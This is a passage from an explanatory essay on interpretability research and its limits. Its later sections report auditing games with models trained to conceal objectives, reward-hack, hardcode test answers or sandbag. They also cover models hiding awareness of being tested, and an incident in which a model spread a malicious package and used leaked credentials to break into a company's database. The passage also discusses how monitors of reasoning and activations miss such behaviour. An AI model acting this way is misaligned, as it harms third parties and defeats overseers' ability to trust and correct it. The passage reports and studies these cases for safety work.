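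The second score matters because a network can have backup circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that a faithful circuit shows what the circuit can do, but not how much the intact model depends on it. If two groups of neurons can each produce "eat" on their own, each has a faithfulness near 1, but removing just one of them changes almost nothing.

Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher switches off the parts outside the circuit, for example by setting them to zero, to their average value, or to a value from another input. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studies how a model learns labels from examples in its prompt. When the labels were symbols, the intact model's margin in favor of the right label was 0.55. Keeping only the circuit's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and giving the others values from other inputs reduced the margin to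 0.27. With no heads kept, it was −0.14. By that test, the circuit accounts for about 60% of the heads' contribution to the margin. The test was lenient because it altered the heads only at the position where the model gives its answer, leaving the processing of the rest of the prompt intact.

These scores are not trivial to achieve. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models with up to about four billion parameters. At the smallest size where the discovered circuit reached 85% faithfulness, random circuits scored 86 to 94 points lower.

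But a good score on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reran the task with two names on GPT-2, using a fast automatic method that kept 5% of the model's connections. On the usual scale, where 1 matches the full model, the circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with letters in place of names did better on the two-person sentences, scoring 0.42.

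Most of these scores also concern the model's most likely output. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's probability distribution over next tokens. The rare outputs whose probability ARC wants to estimate are at the other end of that distribution, so a circuit could score well while omitting everything that produces them.

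For a sparse autoencoder, the corresponding measure is reconstruction error, the part of the internal signal that its features fail to reproduce. If $x$ is the original list of internal values, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's version and $\bar{x}$ is the average list, a common form of the error is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

An error of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation is missing. Because the error is averaged over ordinary text, rare features barely affect it. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and the autoencoder misses the signal there completely. If that signal is of normal size, the omission raises the error by about 0.000001. An autoencoder could therefore have an error close to zero and still lack the one feature that an auditor needs.

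### Tracing one answer at a time

In March 2025, Anthropic published explanations of how a commercial language model arrives at particular answers, and several measures of how incomplete those explanations are. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. In a language model, attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLP layers using a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they can draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the next token.

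In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state first, although it also uses a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

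The features reproduce much of the signal from the MLP layers, but not all of it:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Even the smaller error has large effects after passing through many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its MLP layers, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

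To study a single prompt, researchers add the missing signal back as "error nodes", which affect the rest of the graph but have no explanation. The output then matches the original model's exactly, whether or not the features describe how the model works, so it is more informative to measure how much of the influence on the output comes from features. One measure is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from errors. It is also called completeness, but it differs from the $C$ above. A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because the explained shares multiply along a path. If each step has 80% of its input explained, two steps in a row leave 64% explained.

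A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the team also removes the less important nodes. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The simple diagrams in both papers, such as the one for Dallas, are even smaller and often leave out necessary but uninteresting steps.

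Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict how interventions change the original model's internal activity. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers.

Attribution graphs take the attention layers' choices as given, so they show little of some kinds of computation. In the earlier example of "Clara Webb", the interesting step is how the model finds the word that followed "Clara" the first time. The graph would show only that the model predicts "Webb" because "Webb" occurred earlier. Ameisen and colleagues found this problem with a similar prompt about an "Aunt Sally". Their graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War also leaves out the step in which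 the model recognizes the right answer.

The labels on features are another source of error. The model completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so a feature labeled "say 'during'" must stand for something narrower. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check every possible problem, and they found that they had mislabeled many features when they had looked only at examples of text.

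Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is rough and subjective, and the researchers chose the prompts themselves, so it doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model.

The failures are also unevenly spread. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had been trained on more typical text. A safety researcher would most want an explanation for unusual inputs like this one. Since then, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models fully toward work that could help with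 safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

### Training a model to be simpler

Some researchers train networks to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

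The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm deleted as much of the network as it could while still reaching a target loss (a measure of prediction error), and froze each deleted part at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model of similar ability. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed both tests described above.

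One of these tasks is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and does the task almost perfectly.

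Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a long list, this average should become too small, so the model should close a nested list as if it were a single one. They confirmed the mistake in the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability made it too. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because they used the explanation to predict a failure before anyone had seen it.

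But Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. The team doesn't expect them to match the best ordinary models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with layers that translate between its internal values and those of an existing ordinary model. If this works at scale, researchers could study the sparse model to explain the ordinary one, though they would again be explaining a substitute.

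*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70m.

### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that ordinary models may need less untangling than the field had thought. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the classic evidence for superposition was a mistake. In a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative values separately, since they can have different roles. About 90% of these halves had one main role, another 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

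On this account, much of what looked like a random mixture is a concept that has broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, using later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The 90% figure for Qwen3-32B is less certain, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

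In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. Both times it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist.

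In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to contribute different concepts at different times. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

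The most detailed measurements come from Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialist blocks ("experts"). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's stronger activations token by token, and replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

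*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. If that holds generally, researchers can study the model directly and avoid the reconstruction errors that limit attribution graphs.

Even so, a network can be hard to read as a whole when its individual neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. inneratom-ai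 also notes that Goodfire left one always-active block of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B untouched. Counting that block, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, instead of under 8%.

Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, and the descriptions wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. The connections are also hard to interpret. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer model in which many features share a limited number of channels. Two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection because their channels overlap. A person who reads the weights like a program will find many such connections that do nothing useful or slightly harm the model, and will have to work out which to ignore.

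The new results are also weak evidence about rare behavior. A 2.9% rise in average loss is compatible with losing almost any behavior that appears once in a billion tokens. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes the related objection that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the texts it used, and asks for tests on nonsense, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and malicious prompts.

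### A network small enough to explain completely

None of these scores settles what a complete explanation would look like. ARC has proposed a strict test: a full explanation of why a network performs well should let someone calculate how well it performs. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks for trying this test. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights) and have learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

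The networks for that task read one number at a time and keep a short memory of what they have read. If $x$ is the next number and $m$ is the list of values in memory, which starts at zero, each step replaces $m$ with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Um + vx),$$

where $U$ and $v$ are two sets of weights.

After the last number, the network multiplies its memory by a third set of weights, $S$, to get one score per position, and outputs the position with the highest score.

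The simplest version that ARC describes reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has two memory neurons and ten weights. With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand:

$$v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad U=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After both steps, its first neuron contains $x_1-x_0$ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and its second does the same for $x_0-x_1$. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0. The two positions therefore score 2 and −2, and the network correctly outputs the first position, where the 3 is.

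The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less tidy. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which neurons are active. ARC checked each of the six cases. In four of them, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which cover inputs where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are close together, $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal.

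This is enough to predict the error rate. The inputs follow independent bell curves, so if each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, all directions from the center are equally likely. The mistakes lie in two thin wedges beside the line $x_0=x_1$, each with an angle of about half of $2^{-11}$ radians. As a share of the full circle, that is

$$\frac{2^{-11}}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. Measuring such a small rate takes tens of thousands of random inputs, while the calculation takes a handful of operations.

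ARC also judges whether an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. Every fact about the weights that the explanation relies on, and that could have been otherwise, adds to its total surprise. A fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit. For this network, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 bits for which coefficient was larger in four of the cases, and about 22 bits for the near match between coefficients in the other two, for a total of about 40 bits. Training also had to select the network from many worse ones, and ARC thinks 40 bits is a plausible measure of how much selection that took. If so, the explanation leaves no coincidences unexplained, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood.

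Checking every case soon becomes impossible, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. This method estimated the network's accuracy roughly as efficiently as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands this network too.

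The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and 16 memory neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC doesn't understand this network, but it has worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another stores how much the latest number exceeds that value. After 1, 4, 2 and 6, the first holds 4 and the second holds 2. The other three help track what the largest number would be if one of the recent numbers were missing.

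This strategy is sensible for the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that tracks all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16, so the trained network must work at least partly differently. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to anything in the hand-built version.

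By the usual standards of interpretability, this is a good partial result. The five descriptions are specific, and anyone can check them against the weights. But they can't be used to predict the trained network's accuracy. Without analysis, one would guess 10%, since there are ten positions. The 99% figure applies only to the hand-built network. Predicting the trained network's 95.3% would require accounting for the sequences on which it fails, which depend on the 11 unexplained neurons and on the small errors in the five approximate descriptions. Nobody knows how much of the network's success the five neurons account for.

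Running the network on 10,000 random sequences measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy as well as sampling does with the same computation. To prevent lucky guesses, it suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then checking whether the estimates follow the change. ARC would regard success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, as a major research breakthrough. Language models with billions of parameters can easily do the same tasks, so ARC considers fully understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones.

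## What incomplete explanations have done for auditing and debugging

ARC can describe five of the 16 neurons in its ten-number network, which is too few to predict how often the network errs. If partial explanations are useful anywhere, they should be useful for finding hidden faults, because a hint about where to look may be enough, and ordinary testing can then confirm whether the fault is there.

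A fair test compares people who have tools for inspecting a model's internals with people who don't. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an early critique of the field, argued that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it.

### Searching for planted behavior

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025, using a model they had trained to conceal its objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

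The game showed that an audit can expose an objective a model has learned to hide, but it is weak evidence for the value of internal tools in particular. Semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good baseline against the sparse autoencoders. Four teams and one model are also too few to compare tools, and people who know the answer can't play again.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat a search as often as needed. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the behavior, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

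The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model in all 13 set-ups, and in most of them it also had one extra tool. In each run, it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess described the behavior. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
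| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that has already begun, with a second model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods, which use only the target model's inputs and outputs. Each takes the target out of its usual role, in which it has learned to withhold information. Without a second model to supply varied prompts, these tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue raw text, it never did so.

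Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five internal tools: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering (adding a direction to the internal values while the model runs), a method that reads the model's provisional next word partway through its layers, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal values in words. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had the same milder training but had learned from demonstrations. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with stricter training.

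The four groups contain 14 models each, so the average effect over all 56 is close to zero. Much of the harm came from honesty steering, because steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating. Averaged the same way, the other four internal tools are about three points ahead of chat alone, while the best black-box tools are 16 to 22 points ahead.

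Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent identified this behavior in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight of 16 using the autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The team had developed its tools on twelve models, including this one, so the tools may suit it unusually well.

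A relevant feature doesn't help if the investigator misses its meaning. One model hardcoded the expected answers to programming tests and presented the result as a complete solution. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the fault, but the investigating agent, Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better agent might have made the connection, since Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

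The target models may have been unusually easy to interpret, however, because training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small and interpretable part of its internal values. A fault that emerged from ordinary training could be spread more widely.

A newer tool has done better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. $V$ turns internal values $h$ into a paragraph of text, and $R$ tries to recover the values from the paragraph alone. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $R(V(h))$, so the paragraph must carry information about $h$. On an automated benchmark that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training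 data. This is the best evidence so far that internal tools add something to an audit, although the benchmark had only one target.

Taylor and colleagues ran auditing games in 2025 with models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Neither black-box methods nor simple methods that examined the models' internals could consistently distinguish these models from ones that were just weak. Further training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some of the honest models, which could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that they had been sandbagging too.

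### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already done a lot of work on sparse autoencoders when it tested them on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user intends harm. Some of these prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. The test also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

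Their baseline was a linear probe. If $h$ is the list of internal values at some point in the model, the probe computes

$$w \cdot h + b$$

and flags the prompt if the result is high enough. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labeled examples. The alternative classifier could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. Smith and colleagues expected it to generalize better, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that neither had encountered.

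The linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. A classifier with a single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse than the probe on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal values. It did significantly worse than a probe on the original values, which suggests the autoencoder discards information about harmful intent.

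The team responded by giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. It based this decision partly on other negative results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent advantages. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later reported that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known beforehand.

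The DeepMind project also exposed a flaw in its training data, which combined harmful prompts from one collection with harmless prompts from another. Smith and colleagues found that some of the features their sparse classifiers relied on responded to formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Because the two collections differed in these details, a classifier could separate them without learning anything about harm. The team gave both collections the same formatting and ran the comparison on the cleaned data.

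To make this repair, the researchers needed only a readable list of what the classifier was using, not an explanation of how the model recognizes harm. When they saw a feature for brackets, they knew something was wrong. The cleanup probably also helped the linear probe that outperformed the autoencoder, since the probe might otherwise have learned the same accidental cues and failed on new prompts. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without the autoencoder, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on spurious patterns with simpler methods.

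### Whether a probe counts as understanding

Linear probes are attractive for deployed systems because they need so little computation. The model in the DeepMind experiment has nine billion weights, and a probe on one of its layers needs 3,584 multiplications per token, less than a millionth of what the model needs. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could already use probes as low-compute monitors for unsafe behavior. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, "I have become a big convert to probes" and called them boring but effective. At Anthropic, Lindsey now says that improving and deploying monitors that read internal values is one of the interpretability team's urgent tasks.

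A probe provides very little understanding of a model, so probes are weak support for the view that partial understanding is useful by itself. A probe identifies a weighted sum of internal values that correlates with harmful requests. Smith and colleagues point out that the sum may mix many concepts, and that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. The refusal direction that Angell and colleagues used provides stronger knowledge, because removing it changes what the model does.

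A probe also fails more like an estimator than like a circuit explanation. It still returns a number when given a kind of input missing from its training data, and nobody can tell from the number that the input was unfamiliar. Users can measure its error rate on examples they already have, but not on a kind of deception that nobody has seen.

### Assessments before release

Developers have begun using internal tools to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, was far better at recognizing tests than its predecessors, according to Transformer's April 2026 article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. If the model behaved well because it guessed it was being tested, its test results would be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

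Lindsey's team steered the model against this awareness during testing. The simplest way to do this is to find the associated direction and subtract it while the model runs, as Angell and colleagues did for refusal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda concludes from the episode that simple steering was more effective than complex methods. The DeepMind team also used the episode as the motivating example of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argues for judging interpretability by practical tasks.

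Suppressing a model's sense of being tested is more informative when its behavior changes. Suppose a model refuses to take part in sabotage in 99 of 100 tests, but in only 80 after researchers subtract the direction in its activations that represents this sense. The developer has learned that the original score was too optimistic, provided that subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size doesn't have the same effect. If the model still refuses 99 times, it may be safe, or the direction may have captured only part of its awareness of being tested.

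By 2026, awareness of being tested had become harder to detect from what a model wrote. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural-language tool and found cases, which they checked with independent methods, where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Someone reading only its written reasoning would have missed them. Transformer reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, seemed even more aware of tests.

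These assessments are the clearest practical success for partial knowledge of a model's internals. The researchers used a direction or a readable summary. They didn't need to trace a circuit, and they didn't explain how the model classifies its situation as a test.

Pre-release audits can still miss serious faults. In January 2026, Anthropic published a test of its auditing methods, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, but a model that means to do harm may hide its intent, and a model can also do harm without intending sabotage. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

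All four incidents happened during security exercises in which models were told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were also told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six runs in which a model attacked real systems. A later search of 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work found only seven. The behavior therefore occurred about once in 24,000 or once in 70 million transcripts, depending on which transcripts are counted.

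When Anthropic recreated the situation for Claude Mythos 5, the model that caused the most worrying incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The testers had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Internal tools of the kind used in these audits couldn't have revealed the behavior without such a test, because they read the values that a particular input produces. To find the danger without running such an input, Anthropic would have needed something closer to what ARC hopes to build.

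### A corrected account of what a model believed

The investigation of Mythos 5 is also a debugging case, because Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation. To attack its target, the model had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its access credentials, and the model used these to enter a security company's database.

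In July 2026, Anthropic attributed a model's attack on real systems mainly to the faulty set-up. The model's written reasoning repeatedly called the environment a simulation, so the attack appeared to be a mistake. This explanation fits the transcript and is easy to believe, but Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

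The researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence it had seen. They showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated them that way only about 1% of the time.

Next they paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers were yes. By the time it published, the figure was near zero, although there was more evidence that the internet was real. Across the sampled points, telling the model that its answer was a private note roughly doubled the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm, from 13% to 27%.

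The most informative experiment changed the evidence. The researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, edited the preceding text, and ran the model again several times:

| | Before the edit | With stronger signs of a real internet |
|---|---|---|
| Says the target may be real | About 11% | 88% |
| Takes the harmful step | About 45% | About 45% |

If the July explanation had been right, the model should have become much less willing to attack once it noticed that the target might be real. But it stopped using its original route only after the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

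Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum influenced how it read new evidence. Anthropic's revised diagnosis is that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless in pursuing the task.

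Anthropic also examined the model's internal values, using the natural-language autoencoders and a second tool that scores how closely those values resemble the ones that usually precede a given word. These readings "weakly suggested" that the model's writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The researchers found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading, but this is the question that a reliable view of its internals would have helped most to answer.

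The internal evidence supported the new diagnosis, but researchers would probably have reached the same one without it. The diagnosis rested mainly on editing and rerunning the transcript, which anyone can do without access to the model's internals. Researchers have more experience interpreting the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than reruns or internal readings. It warns that the natural-language autoencoders can confabulate. Their training rewards a paragraph from which the second model can reconstruct the internal values, and a fluent but false paragraph can sometimes be enough for that.

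The corrected diagnosis led Anthropic to add tests for both faults, including an exercise with the same kind of configuration error. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of the recreated scenarios, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in the training data, but found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning. If the company had kept its first explanation, isolating the exercises from the internet would have seemed enough.

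### Why reading internals may not be reliable enough

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) criticizes a common argument for interpretability that Nanda used to accept. According to that argument, developers need to look inside a model to be confident that it isn't deceiving them, because a deceptive AI can say whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Nanda now calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who make the argument reject black-box methods for being imperfect but overlook serious imperfections in interpretability.

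The main difficulty Nanda raises is proving a negative. An auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, since the tools leave part of the model's internal signal unexplained. It isn't clear whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or even 99.99%. Nanda roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that, without a major breakthrough, either approach will reach it for AI much more capable than people.

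One reply is that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Present methods are far from making this practical. Ameisen and colleagues ran a feature-based version of a model, and it agreed with the original on only half the test prompts. The understood part could also contain something harmful that nobody recognized, since the features may not mean quite what their labels suggest, and many components that each make sense may combine in unexpected ways.

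Nanda's one exception to the pessimism is that very large numbers of capable AI systems doing interpretability research might make breakthroughs that people can't foresee, or simply inspect every feature in detail.

Nanda concludes that developers should keep interpretability as one defense among several. Its value then depends on whether it catches what the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a second monitor that reads the model's activations misses half. If their misses are independent, 5% of dangerous actions escape both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, 10% still escape.

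The Mythos 5 incident suggests that reading a model's text can leave serious gaps. Anthropic tested new monitors that check written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after the fact, and they would have missed the incident because they also accepted the model's insistent claim that it was in a simulation. A monitor of internal values might not have made the same mistake, but the internal evidence from the investigation is too weak to establish that. Other text-based defenses did better. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably catch such behavior, and the filters on one of its released models would have stopped it.

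The balance between the two approaches may also be changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditing games may also exaggerate how well black-box methods will work in practice, because companies train commercial models much harder to sound trustworthy than researchers train the models in these games. If a model's words become less revealing, a mediocre view of its internals could become more valuable even if that view doesn't improve.

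### How much internal evidence supports a claim of low risk

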